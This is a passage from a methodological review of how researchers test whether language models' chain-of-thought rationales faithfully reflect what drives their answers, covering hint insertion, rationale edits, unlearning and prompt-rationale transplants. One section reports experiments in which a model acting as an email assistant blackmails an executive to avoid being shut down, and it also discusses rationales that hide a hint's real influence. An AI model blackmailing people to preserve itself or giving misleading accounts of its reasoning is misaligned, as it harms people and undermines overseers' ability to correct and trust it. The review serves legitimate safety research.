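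They used these matched paraphrases to re-examine MedPerturb, a study that had reported that language models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. The tests covered two Llama models, three yes-or-no questions about treatment and four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty, and adding colourful language. With five ways of measuring a change, that made 120 tests, of which only 5 remained significant after correction for multiple testing. All 5 were for colourful language on the smaller model, so neither gender edit produced a significant result.

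They also ran unchanged prompts ten times to measure the model's own randomness. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than this sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than that of the matched paraphrase. This is direct evidence that sampling and wording are separate threats, because a researcher who ruled out only chance would have accepted all 14 effects.

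A method that rejects so much might be unable to detect anything, so Yang and colleagues ran a positive control in which they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer 87 per cent of the time and the larger one 96 per cent, far above the rates for paraphrases. As a negative control, they kept the question but raised the patient's age by one year. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant difference, and the fifth showed one that was only just significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.046).

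These controls are extreme cases, so a test of occupational bias gives better evidence that the method can detect a subtle effect. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias in Bios dataset, swapped the gendered words, and asked two Qwen models for the person's profession. For Qwen3-32B, changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, an effect too consistent to be chance. But the log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 seldom changed the answer, and the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

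The bias was clear because the analysis used the direction of the change. Paraphrasing can change answers, but there is no reason for it to shift them consistently towards "nurse". The same reasoning supports Matton and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 usually chose the woman for a nursing job, even after they swapped the two applicants' genders. General sensitivity to wording could make the choice less stable, but it would be unlikely to make the model keep choosing whichever applicant was presented as a woman.

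Yang and colleagues caution that paraphrases may not preserve meaning perfectly. In a medical case, a small change of wording can affect how reliable the patient sounds or which diagnoses seem likely. The paraphrase then has a real effect of its own, which makes the baseline too high, so an edit whose effect doesn't exceed the baseline may still matter. They advise reading such a result as a failure to distinguish the edit from the baseline, not as evidence of no effect. Their medical datasets were also small.

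### What this means for inserted words and explicit hints

Tests that insert single words are the most open to doubt about whether the planted feature caused the switch. The search that Atanasova and colleagues ran for answer-changing insertions favours cases in which the model was already close to changing its answer. If many other adjectives would have had the same effect as "blue", then "blue" is a poor account of why the answer changed, and an explanation that omits it leaves out little. To attribute the change to the word itself, a researcher would have to insert other words in the same position and find that they usually leave the answer unchanged.

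The correlation that Siegel and colleagues calculate between a word's effect and its mention is less vulnerable to disturbance from the insertion itself. If every insertion disturbs the model by the same amount, all the measured effects shift by that amount and the correlation stays the same. But disturbance that varies between insertions makes some irrelevant words look influential, which tends to lower the score of a model that reports its reasons accurately.

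Explicit hints have much larger effects, and they push answers towards the option they name. If paraphrasing changes 14 per cent of answers to four-option questions, and those changes are spread evenly over the other three options, about 5 per cent of answers will move to any particular one. The models in Young's study switched to the hinted option between 20 and 45 per cent of the time. The figures come from different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that sensitivity to wording explains a minority of those switches, perhaps a quarter for the model that switched least and a ninth for the one that switched most.

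Which part of the hint caused the switch is less certain. "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" contains an authority, an opinion and the letter C. A model might favour C only because the prompt has just mentioned it. If so, a judge who looks for deference to the professor is looking for the wrong influence, and a rationale that never mentions the professor leaves out nothing that affected the answer. Researchers could check by adding a sentence of similar length that names C for an unrelated reason, such as the label of a lecture hall, and another that cites a professor but names no option.

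The results of such a control can be used directly in the bounds on causal recall. Suppose the running example's model gives the hinted answer 20 per cent of the time with the bare question, but 25 per cent of the time when the prompt includes a neutral sentence about a professor. With the neutral prompt as the comparison, p0 is 0.25 and R falls from 0.75 to about 0.69. Causal recall then lies between 0.13 and 0.58 instead of between 0.20 and 0.53. The range is wider, but it now concerns answers that depended on what the professor recommended, which are the answers for which the judge expects an acknowledgment.

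## Tests that edit the rationale

Researchers can edit the rationale and leave the prompt unchanged to distinguish a model that bases its answer on the rationale from one that ignores it. A planted-feature test cannot distinguish between these two models.

### The original four edits

Most later work adapts edits that Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had a chat model with 175 billion parameters write 100 rationales for each question in eight multiple-choice datasets. The rationales averaged four sentences.

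In the *truncation* test, researchers cut the rationale after each sentence in turn and have the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same from the first sentence on, the rest of the reasoning is probably post hoc, meaning the model wrote it after the conclusion was fixed.

In the *insert a mistake* test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the rationale to include an error. The original model then wrote the rest of the rationale and answered. In one example, the true share of television owners with at least four sets was 24 per cent, and the mistake changed it to 20. The model then calculated 6 per cent of the population instead of 7.2. Since 6 was not an option, it chose 4.67 per cent, even though the correct answer, 7.2, was slightly closer to 6.

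The other two edits tested whether a rationale could improve answers by some means other than its stated content. *Paraphrasing* reworded the start of the rationale, in case the model had encoded information in its choice of words. *Filler tokens* replaced the whole rationale with rows of dots, in case the model only needed the extra computation that comes with a longer text.

The rationale changed the final answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems. Reliance on the rationale did not correspond to how much it improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet truncating the rationale changed the answer more often than on any other task except algebra. Paraphrasing the rationale left accuracy almost unchanged, and replacing it with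 filler tokens gave no improvement over having no rationale. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

These results predate models trained to reason at length, and the finding about filler tokens does not hold in general. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Pfau and colleagues in which the extra computation accounted for part of the benefit of longer outputs.

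### The effect that an edit measures

Each test compares the model's answers after two texts, r and r′, with the prompt x held fixed:

Δ = P(Y(x, r′) = 1) − P(Y(x, r) = 1)

Many of these tests plant no feature, so here Y=1 means that the model gives the same answer as in the unedited run. Because the researcher chooses both texts, identifying Δ does not require cross-world independence.

Tests with the same name can use different r and r′, which can change the result. Lanham and colleagues compared dots with an empty rationale to see whether dots help, while Zaman and Srivastava compared an ellipsis with the model's own rationale to see whether the rationale matters. A model could show no effect in the first comparison and a large one in the second.

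If the model continues writing after the edit, r′ consists of the edited opening and whatever the model writes next, so it can vary between samples. The test then measures the total effect of the edited sentence, including its effect through later sentences. If the researcher keeps the later sentences as they were, the test measures only the effect that does not pass through them. Those sentences may also repeat the original content and so hide the edit's influence.

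Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, so the paraphrasing result shows that wording did not drive performance, though wording may still have affected individual answers. Counting changed answers can overstate an edit's effect, because sampling noise can change an answer even when the edit did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by comparing answer probabilities or rerunning the unedited text as a baseline.

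The result also depends on which rationales researchers edit. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps only in rationales that led to a correct answer, which is common practice. The model can solve the questions in this sample, so it is more likely to have a way of reaching the answer other than through the rationale.

Even a large Δ is evidence for only one link of the mediated path, the arrow from R to Y. A mediated effect also requires the hint to change the rationale. Suppose a model always copies its answer from the last line of its rationale, but a hint has no effect on what it writes. Editing the last line will always change the answer, but the hint's indirect effects are zero. The natural indirect effects compare the rationales that the model writes with and without the hint. A rationale that has been replaced with an ellipsis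 or given an inserted error is usually neither of these, so making that comparison requires a transplant.

### Edits with a known correct response

A changed answer is only weak evidence that the model followed the edited text, because the new answer may not be the one the text supports. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Breaking the Chain* by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule converts an intermediate result into an answer. In a chemistry-grading task, for example, the model marks each item on a weighted rubric as true or false and then gives a total score. If a researcher flips one of these marks, only one new score is correct. In the other tasks, the intermediate result is a set of answers to fact-checking questions, a query on a table, or a trace of the values in a short program.

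One study measured how often the answer matched the model's own intermediate result, and how often it both did so and matched the edited version when that result was edited. Averaged over twelve models, the second rate was lower than the first by 18 percentage points for grading, 24 for fact-checking, 24 for programs and 7 for tables.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the second rate requires the model to match both before and after the edit. If a model matched 80 per cent of the time before the edit and, independently, 80 per cent of the time after it, the gap would be 16 points even though the edit made no difference. On the grading task, Qwen-3 32B matched its own rubric 85 per cent of the time and the edited rubric 86 per cent of the time, but had a gap of 10 points. The program traces provide much better evidence that models ignore edits. The largest model, Qwen3-235B,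 matched its own trace 74 per cent of the time and the edited trace only 17 per cent. It could see the program and its input, so it could work out the output without the trace.

When the models passed the intermediate result to an external tool that applied the rule, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in applying the rule. However, the tool never sees the original question, so the model cannot compute the final answer directly from the prompt. The gap should therefore shrink whether the models had struggled to apply the rule or had bypassed the trace. For the programs, Somov and colleagues favour the explanation that capable models bypassed the trace.

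They also found that models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. But the two kinds of edit apply to different questions. Researchers can correct an error only where the model made one, and those questions may be harder.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested free text on a larger scale. For 7,186 problems in seven areas, they had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They placed it at the start of the reasoning of twelve open models and let each model continue. A judge then identified the position taken in each part of the output. A model counted as faithful on a problem if it met two conditions:

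- Its outputs with and without the flawed argument were both coherent, meaning that it explained any change of position.
- The flawed argument changed either the conclusion of its reasoning or its final answer.

The test used only cases in which the flawed argument opposed the model's own position, which were about 73 per cent of all cases on average. The models failed in 49.7 per cent of evaluated cases. Pass rates were 24 per cent on code, 28 per cent on mathematics and 70 per cent on legal questions. Adding reinforcement learning to supervised training lowered the pass rate from 60 to 46 per cent for one model family and from 61 to 51 per cent for another.

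Most failures came from incoherence after the edit, such as an unexplained change of position, and fewer from a lack of influence, so the 49.7 per cent does not estimate how often the text had no effect. A good response can also fail the second condition. A model that points out the flaw in the inserted argument and returns to its original answer fails because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, even though its reply clearly took the argument into account.

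### Unlearning a step

Deleting a sentence from a rationale leaves any knowledge of its content in the model's weights. If the deleted sentence stated that whales are mammals, the model can still use that fact when it answers. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the weights instead of the text.

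For each sentence in a rationale, the researchers trained a copy of the model to make that sentence less probable. They adjusted only one weight matrix in each layer, a type that earlier research had linked to stored facts. They then asked the original and altered models to answer *without* writing a rationale. They counted the rationale as faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changed the answer.

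The method needs controls because careless retraining could damage the model's general abilities. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, unlearning reduced the probability of the target sentence by 48.3 per cent on average. On 20 other questions from the dataset, the altered models gave the same answers as before 95.7 per cent of the time, and the average score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed.

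Tutek and colleagues describe their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. An unchanged answer might mean that unlearning failed, or that the model had another valid route to the answer, so some faithful rationales will not pass. But a lower bound also requires that rationales do not pass by accident. If unlearning a sentence changes 4.3 per cent of answers to other questions, independently for each sentence, a five-sentence rationale would pass by accident about 20 per cent of the time (1 − 0.957⁵). The true figure could be smaller because, as they point out, some of the other questions may have needed the unlearned fact, but it is still too large to ignore.

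This test compares Y_θ(x, ∅) with Y_θ′(x, ∅), where θ is the original weights, θ′ is the altered weights and ∅ is an empty rationale. It does not estimate Δ. The rationale only determines what the model unlearns. The result indicates whether the model relies on the knowledge in the rationale when it answers without writing one. A rationale can therefore pass because it accurately describes the basis of an answer, even if the model never needed to write it.

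### Silent rationales under both tests

Zaman and Srivastava applied the filler-token and unlearning tests to silent rationales, those that had failed the mention test. They kept the hint in the prompt throughout. The table combines their counts across all datasets and all three hint types. A rationale passes if the answer changes.

| Model | Silent rationales | Passed filler-token test | Passed unlearning test |
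|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it | 4,570 | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 745 | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2,503 | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 890 | 32 of 890 (4%) | Not tested |
| Qwen-3-32B | 593 | 151 of 587 (26%) | Not tested |

The filler-token results show that a rationale can affect the answer even when it does not mention the hint. The results vary with the type of hint. Qwen-3-32B changed its answer in 61 per cent of cases when the hints were black squares, but only 12 per cent when they were metadata tags. A tag states the answer, so the model can use it without a rationale. The judge's errors do not seem to explain the results, since the pattern was much the same when Zaman and Srivastava kept only rationales that contained no words from the hint.

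The two percentages for each model measure different things, mostly on different rationales. The unlearning test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without its rationale. A rationale passes the filler-token test when replacing it with an ellipsis changes the answer. Using an ellipsis is not quite the same as removing the rationale, but the counts are similar. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 443 rationales failed the filler-token test and 400 were eligible for unlearning. So most rationales that pass the unlearning test are probably ones the model did not need for its answer. The 76 per cent should not be read as the share of silent rationales that influenced the answer.

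### Why a null result does not show that the text was idle

An answer is *overdetermined* when it has more than one sufficient cause. For example, a rationale might contain two arguments for option C, either of which would be enough to make the model answer C.

| First argument | Second argument | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | C |
| Removed | Kept | C |
| Kept | Removed | C |
| Removed | Removed | B |

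A researcher who removes one argument at a time will find no effect from either, even though the text decided the answer.

Kang and colleagues found a real case in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They had the model add three-digit numbers and used 256 rationales in a standard format. The rationale for 111 + 435, for example, runs 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. So 511 appears twice before the model writes 541. If the model relies on 511, changing it to 611 should lead the model to write 641.

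Changing the first copy had this effect 9.4 per cent of the time, changing the second had it 21.1 per cent of the time, and changing both had it every time. The rationale also repeats the final total twice after calculating it. When Kang and colleagues changed only the last repeat, the model always gave the user the original total. When they changed both, it gave the altered total 99.2 per cent of the time.

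The second cause can also lie outside the text. A model might copy the total from its rationale if there is one and otherwise calculate it from the prompt. Replacing the rationale with an ellipsis would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the model copied it from the rationale in the unedited run. Replacing the total with a wrong number would reveal the dependence. A Δ of zero therefore applies only to the two texts compared.

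### When an edit changes the process

An edit can also make a model stop relying on a step it would otherwise use. Across five steps of the addition task, the model's next output followed a changed number only 39.3 per cent of the time on average. One explanation is that the model mostly calculates its results without using the written steps. Kang and colleagues proposed another, that the model uses the steps in ordinary runs but relies on them less when it detects an error.

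They first let the model continue freely after an error and sorted its responses into four categories. Two researchers labelled 60 responses by hand, and a language model labelled all 3,072.

| Response to the error | By hand | By language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Correction:** the model points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| **Follow-through:** it carries the error into the final answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
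| **Recovery:** it adds an unnecessary step that leads back to the correct total | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| **Override:** it reasons with the error, then states the correct total anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The 60 responses came from only five sums, so the percentages in the first column are rough. Still, these results expose a problem with the inserted-mistake test, which counts an unchanged answer as evidence of post-hoc reasoning. Both correction and follow-through suggest that the model uses the text, but only follow-through changes the answer. In most cases here, the answer stayed the same because the model had corrected the mistake. Kang and colleagues add that a correction could be a rationalisation, if the model already has the total and is only making the text agree with it.

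They then looked inside the model at the step that normally produces 541. They altered the activations for that number, one layer at a time, instead of changing the number in the text. The output mostly followed the change when they made it in layers 5 to 19, and mostly stayed the same when they made it earlier or later. A late change may come after the model has determined its output. The failure of early changes fits the idea that the first few layers detect the conflict and later layers respond to it.

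The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on attention, the mechanism that controls how much the computation at one position draws on each earlier position. The researchers recorded attention patterns from 20 other sums without errors and forced the model to use those patterns while processing a changed number. The output followed the change 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when attention was free to adjust. To control for disruption from freezing attention, they also used patterns from sums that contained an error, and the output then followed the change 14.7 per cent of the time.

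This is good evidence that the model relied on the number more before the edit than its response to the edit suggested. The finding may not apply widely, since it concerns one step of an easy task, and the same procedure lowered the rate for the step in which the model copies the final total. When both copies of 511 were changed to 611, the model always followed them, even though 611 contradicted the sum just before it. This suggests a narrower explanation, that the model may have relied less on the number because the two copies disagreed rather than because there was an error.

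Δ still correctly measures the difference between the answers after the two texts, and the network's weights are the same in both runs. The influence of one number depends on the surrounding text, an interaction like the one between prompt and rationale. But we can't infer from the edited run how the model produced its answer in the unedited one. That inference can also err in the opposite direction, because an inserted argument may be more persuasive than the sentence it replaced.

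### Edits the model might have written itself

Using edits that fit the context can reduce this problem. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* if not. An on-policy edit satisfies the overlap assumption for the sentence it changes.

Macar and colleagues compared off-policy and on-policy sentences in a scenario where a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down. Models in this situation sometimes blackmail the executive. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand, or took them from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy sentences,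 they had the model generate many possible next sentences and selected those with the intended meaning.

Handwritten (off-policy) sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, while some resampled (on-policy) sentences eliminated it. The immediate effects on the reasoning differed less. The model ignored 24.5 per cent of handwritten sentences and 11.4 per cent of resampled ones, but it changed its plan about equally often, after 64.7 and 67.4 per cent of them respectively.

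On mathematics problems, the pattern was partly reversed. Resampled sentences had no immediate effect 32.3 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 per cent for handwritten ones, although the resampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect on a five-point scale. Handwritten edits therefore do not always understate the influence of the text.

The resampled sentences may also have had larger effects on blackmail partly because they were more specific than the handwritten ones. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", is an objection to the specific plan described just before it, whereas a handwritten sentence such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would fit almost anywhere. A fair test of on-policy edits would compare them with handwritten sentences that raise the same objection.

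On-policy edits have a clear estimand. Let p be the rationale up to the edit, q(s) the probability that the model writes sentence s next, and m(s) the probability of blackmail if the model continues from s. If A is the set of sentences that express doubt, with total probability q(A), the effect is

τ = Σ_{s in A} [q(s) / q(A)] m(s) − Σ_s q(s) m(s)

The first term is the rate of blackmail when the model's next sentence expresses doubt, and the second is the rate when it writes whatever it normally would. Suppose the model expresses doubt 10 per cent of the time, and blackmails 30 per cent of the time when it does and 80 per cent when it doesn't. The normal rate is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75, so τ is 0.30 − 0.75 = −0.45. Comparing doubt with its absence would give 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50.

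This is a total effect, since all later text can change in response. Estimating it requires no adjustment for confounding, because every run starts from the same prompt and the same opening, with fresh sampling noise. Like Δ, it measures only the effect of the text on the outcome, not whether a planted feature changed the text.

On-policy edits also cannot show how a model would respond to text it never produces, such as a particular arithmetic mistake. They do not solve overdetermination either, because replacing one sentence leaves any other sentence with the same content in place.

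### Removed content that returns

When the model continues after an edit, it may write the removed idea again a few sentences later. The final answer then stays the same even if the idea was essential. Macar and colleagues call this tendency *resilience* and measured it. They removed a sentence, let the model continue, and searched the new text for a sentence with a similar meaning. If they found one, they resampled from that point, and repeated this until the idea no longer appeared. The number of repetitions is the sentence's resilience score.

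They then compared outcomes when the idea was completely absent with outcomes when the original sentence was present. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation, such as one stating that survival is the model's main goal, disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their absence barely affected the outcome. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. A simpler measure that did not account for ideas that returned after removal had shown little difference between types of sentence.

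Resampling from the point where the idea returns keeps the direction that the run had already taken, which avoids most of the bias that discarding such runs would cause. Suppose that, after the sentence is removed, half the runs take a cautious direction, in which the idea never returns and blackmail follows 10 per cent of the time. The other half take an aggressive direction, in which the idea returns in 80 per cent of runs and blackmail follows 90 per cent of the time whether or not it returns. The idea therefore has no effect, and the overall rate of blackmail is 50 per cent. If a researcher discarded every run in which the idea returned, most of the aggressive runs would be lost, and the rate among the remaining runs would be (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.6, or about 23 per cent. Resampling can still leave some bias if researchers limit the number of rounds and drop the runs in which the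 idea keeps returning.

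## Tests that move a rationale from one prompt to another

Editing a rationale tests whether the answer depends on the text, and planting a hint in the prompt tests whether the hint changes the answer. To measure how much of the hint's effect passes through the text, researchers take a rationale that the model wrote with the hint and place it after the prompt without the hint, or vice versa.

### The crossed design

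A full experiment crosses both prompts with both kinds of rationale:

1. For each question, the model writes K rationales without the hint and K with it, using fresh sampling noise each time.
2. The researcher places every rationale after both prompts, which makes 4K pairings.
3. In each pairing, the researcher ends the rationale, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability of the hinted option.
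4. The researcher averages these probabilities within each of the four cells for that question, and then averages each cell over all questions.
5. Subtracting one cell from another gives the effects.
6. To obtain an interval, the researcher draws a new set of questions from the original set, with replacement, and recalculates every effect. After several thousand repetitions of this procedure, called a bootstrap, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

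For the third step, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) adds the marker that ends the reasoning and a fixed opening for the answer, then lets the model complete the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reads the model's scores for the four option letters and rescales them to add up to 1. Both papers apply these methods to shortened rationales under an unchanged prompt, but the methods also work for hybrids. The bootstrap redraws whole questions because extra runs on one question don't show how the model treats other questions.

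Applying this procedure to the hypothetical model from the four-number example should give averages close to 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.80, and therefore about the same direct and indirect effects as those calculated earlier.

Using each rationale in two cells makes the estimates more precise. In the version of the example with firm and inconclusive rationales, adding the hint to the prompt raises the probability of the hinted option by 0.30 after an inconclusive rationale and not at all after a firm one. With one rationale for each of 500 questions, the standard error of the natural direct effect is about 0.007. If the researcher used different rationales in the two cells and sampled a single answer from each pairing, the standard error would be about 0.028, and reaching the same precision would take about 17 times as many questions. The hybrids also take little extra computation, because reading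 off an answer takes much less than writing a long rationale.

### Two early experiments

Paul and colleagues crossed prompts and rationales in 2024, but changed the whole problem instead of adding a hint. Writing 0 for the original problem and 1 for the changed one, they calculated

direct effect = accuracy(problem 0, rationale 0) − accuracy(problem 1, rationale 0)

indirect effect = accuracy(problem 0, rationale 0) − accuracy(problem 0, rationale 1)

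On mathematics word problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56 points and a direct effect of 1, whereas GPT-4 had 21 and 30. On StrategyQA, however, GPT-4 had the larger indirect effect. A small indirect effect is not necessarily a fault in this test, because a model that detects that the reasoning is about a different problem should ignore it.

Both formulas start from the same cell, so the two effects leave out the interaction and need not add up to the total. On a test of causal understanding, GPT-4's effects were 29.1 and 48 points. Their sum, 77.1 points, is more than its accuracy could have fallen, since it scored only 72.5 per cent on the task.

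Paul and colleagues gave rationales written by GPT-4 to models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and called the result a "controlled indirect effect". The result measures how a model responds to another model's text. It is not a natural indirect effect, and Pearl's framework does not define a controlled indirect effect.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, kept the model's own rationale and added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The model had written the rationale without that sentence, so the change in accuracy is a natural direct effect. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 78 to 23 per cent on long addition but stayed at about 74 per cent on word problems. When they instead replaced the numbers in the rationale with random ones, accuracy fell from 74 to 2 per cent on word problems and hardly changed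 on addition. They did not move rationales written with the suggestion into prompts without it, so they could not estimate the suggestion's indirect effect.

They then classified each task by which effects were statistically significant. If only the rationale had a significant effect, they called the task a "causal chain", in which the prompt affects the answer only through the rationale. FOLIO, a set of 204 logic questions, counted as a causal chain because the wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, which was not significant. ProofWriter did not count as one, because a smaller fall of 1.7 points was significant with 600 questions. The label therefore depends partly on the number of questions. Convincing evidence of complete mediation would require direct effects with confidence intervals close to zero, for many different rationales.

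### Silent rationales that carry a hint's effect

In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava used hybrid runs to ask whether a rationale can carry a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. Let p(x, r) be the probability that the model gives to the hinted option after prompt x and rationale r. They estimated

NDE = E[p(1, R(0)) − p(0, R(0))]

NIE = E[p(0, R(1)) − p(0, R(0))]

What they call the natural indirect effect (NIE) is the pure indirect effect. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and gemma-3-4b-it on StrategyQA and two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA. They also tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA.

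With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero in all nine combinations of small model and task. Neither the direct nor the indirect effect was consistently larger. The direct effect was larger for gemma-3-4b-it on both science sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The indirect effect was also distinguishable from zero for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on both of its tasks and for Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA.

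The type of hint made a clearer difference. The direct effect was usually larger with metadata tags, and the indirect effect was usually larger with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava attribute this to how openly each hint gives the answer. A model can take the answer from a tag and then write a justification for it, whereas with the subtler black squares the answer depends more on the rationale.

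They also estimated both effects on the combined probability of the other options. The indirect effect exceeded the direct effect in more cases here than for the hinted option, and they concluded that a silent rationale can also work by suppressing alternatives. A simpler explanation is that some probability moved to or from tokens that are not options, such as the first word of a sentence. Without such movement, any fall in the probability of the other options would exactly match the rise in that of the hinted one, and the two comparisons would always agree. Rescaling the option probabilities, as in *Reasoning Theater*, would keep this movement out of the estimate.

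### Whether the text matters while the hint is present

Zaman and Srivastava conclude from the indirect effects that silent rationales are not purely post hoc. The pure indirect effect cannot establish this, because both of its terms use a prompt without the hint.

Suppose a model follows a metadata tag whenever the prompt contains one, and otherwise follows its rationale. With the tag in the prompt, it gives the tagged answer with probability 0.95, whatever the rationale. Without the tag, the probability is 0.05 after an ordinary rationale and 0.70 after one written with the tag. The total indirect effect is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, because in every run with the tag, the model would have given the same answer after an ordinary rationale. Yet the pure indirect effect is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, which looks like strong mediation.

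*Faithfulness as Information Flow* makes a related distinction between a rationale that is *sufficient* for an answer and one that is *necessary* for it. A pure indirect effect shows that the hinted rationale can produce the answer without the hint in the prompt, while a total indirect effect shows that, with the hint in the prompt, the answer depends on having that rationale instead of an ordinary one. A claim that the model did not rationalise after the fact needs evidence of a total indirect effect.

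In this example the direct effect is 0.90, so the two pure effects add up to 1.55, although the total effect is 0.90. In the four-number example they add up to less than the total effect. Because the sum can be larger or smaller than the total effect, the two effects that Zaman and Srivastava estimated are not enough to calculate the missing total indirect effect. That calculation requires p(1, R(1)), which comes from the ordinary run with the hint and needs no new hybrid.

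With metadata tags, Qwen-3-32B had a negative indirect effect on both tasks. The model was less likely to choose the tagged option after a rationale written with the tag than after one written without it. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the rationales of reasoning models may suppress this kind of hint. The effect is probably small in absolute terms, because they always hinted at an option other than the model's original answer, and such an option usually starts with a low probability, which cannot fall far. Qwen-3-32B still switched to the tagged answer on 173 of 229 StrategyQA questions, so in many of these runs the model may have followed the tag over its rationale. If so, an attentive reader might notice that the rationale supports a different answer from the one the model gives.

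### Which rationales the averages cover

Zaman and Srivastava restricted the analysis to rationales that do not mention the hint. Since the hint affects whether a rationale mentions it, this restriction selects on a consequence of the hint. Their models always chose the most probable token, so each question had only one rationale generated with the hint in the prompt, and excluding it removed the question from the analysis. The estimates can be correct for the remaining questions, but they are not the hint's effects on the whole dataset.

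When rationales are sampled, analysing only those that don't mention the hint would distort the comparison between the direct and indirect effects. Suppose that on one question, half of the rationales written with the hint mention it and raise the probability of the hinted answer by 0.50, while the other half don't mention it and raise the probability by 0.10. The pure indirect effect is 0.30, but an analysis of only the second half would give 0.10. The direct effect would not change, because it uses only rationales written without the hint. The analysis would therefore understate how much of the hint's effect passes through the rationale.

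The contrast between tags and black squares might come from selecting switched answers. It is unlikely to come from selecting silent rationales, since the judge found almost no acknowledgments of either hint. On ARC-Easy, gemma-3-4b-it switched to the hinted answer on 2,282 of 2,376 questions with the tag, but on only 69 with the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava do not say whether the mediation analysis was limited to switched answers. If it was, the average for tags covers nearly the whole dataset, while the average for black squares covers only the 3 per cent of questions on which a weak hint was enough to change the answer. The model may have been unsure about those questions and more easily swayed by its rationale.

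The judge may also have introduced errors. Its precision in detecting acknowledgments of the hint was 36 per cent and its recall was 31 per cent. Of the 86 rationales it classified as silent, 11 (about 13 per cent) did acknowledge the hint. A GPT-4o judge had a precision of 80 per cent on the same rationales but missed about as many acknowledgments. As a robustness check, Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler-token and unlearning tests using only rationales without words from the hint. They did not describe repeating the mediation analysis in this way.

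It may not have needed one. They left Qwen-3-32B out of the mediation analysis for the professor hint on OpenbookQA because every rationale contained words related to the hint, although the judge had labelled 55 of them silent. This suggests that they selected rationales by wording rather than by the judge's labels. Even if they relied on the judge, misclassifying 13 per cent of the rationales could have added at most about 0.13 to an indirect effect.

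### Copying a stated conclusion

A rationale can have a large indirect effect without explaining the answer. Suppose a model reads the hint, settles on B, writes a few paragraphs about the topic, ends with "so the answer is B", and then copies that letter into its final answer. If the researcher transplants this rationale into a prompt without the hint, the model copies the B again. The pure and total indirect effects are both 1 and the direct effect is 0, so mediation is complete. These estimates are correct, because a different last line would have changed the answer, but the paragraphs before that line had no effect on it.

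One of the examples that Zaman and Srivastava print asks whether a coin could be transported along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model wrote that mercury would resist the coin's movement and that the coin would probably sink, and concluded "No". With the professor hint, it wrote that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along, and concluded "Yes". Both rationales end by stating their answer, as do all the other hinted examples they print, so the model might have answered "Yes" after the transplant because of the argument or because of the last line.

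A researcher can separate these explanations by cutting both rationales just before the first sentence that states an answer, then pairing each shortened version with each prompt. If copying the stated answer accounts for the whole indirect effect, the effect should disappear. If the effect instead falls from 0.30 to 0.06, for example, the earlier text can account for about a fifth of the original effect.

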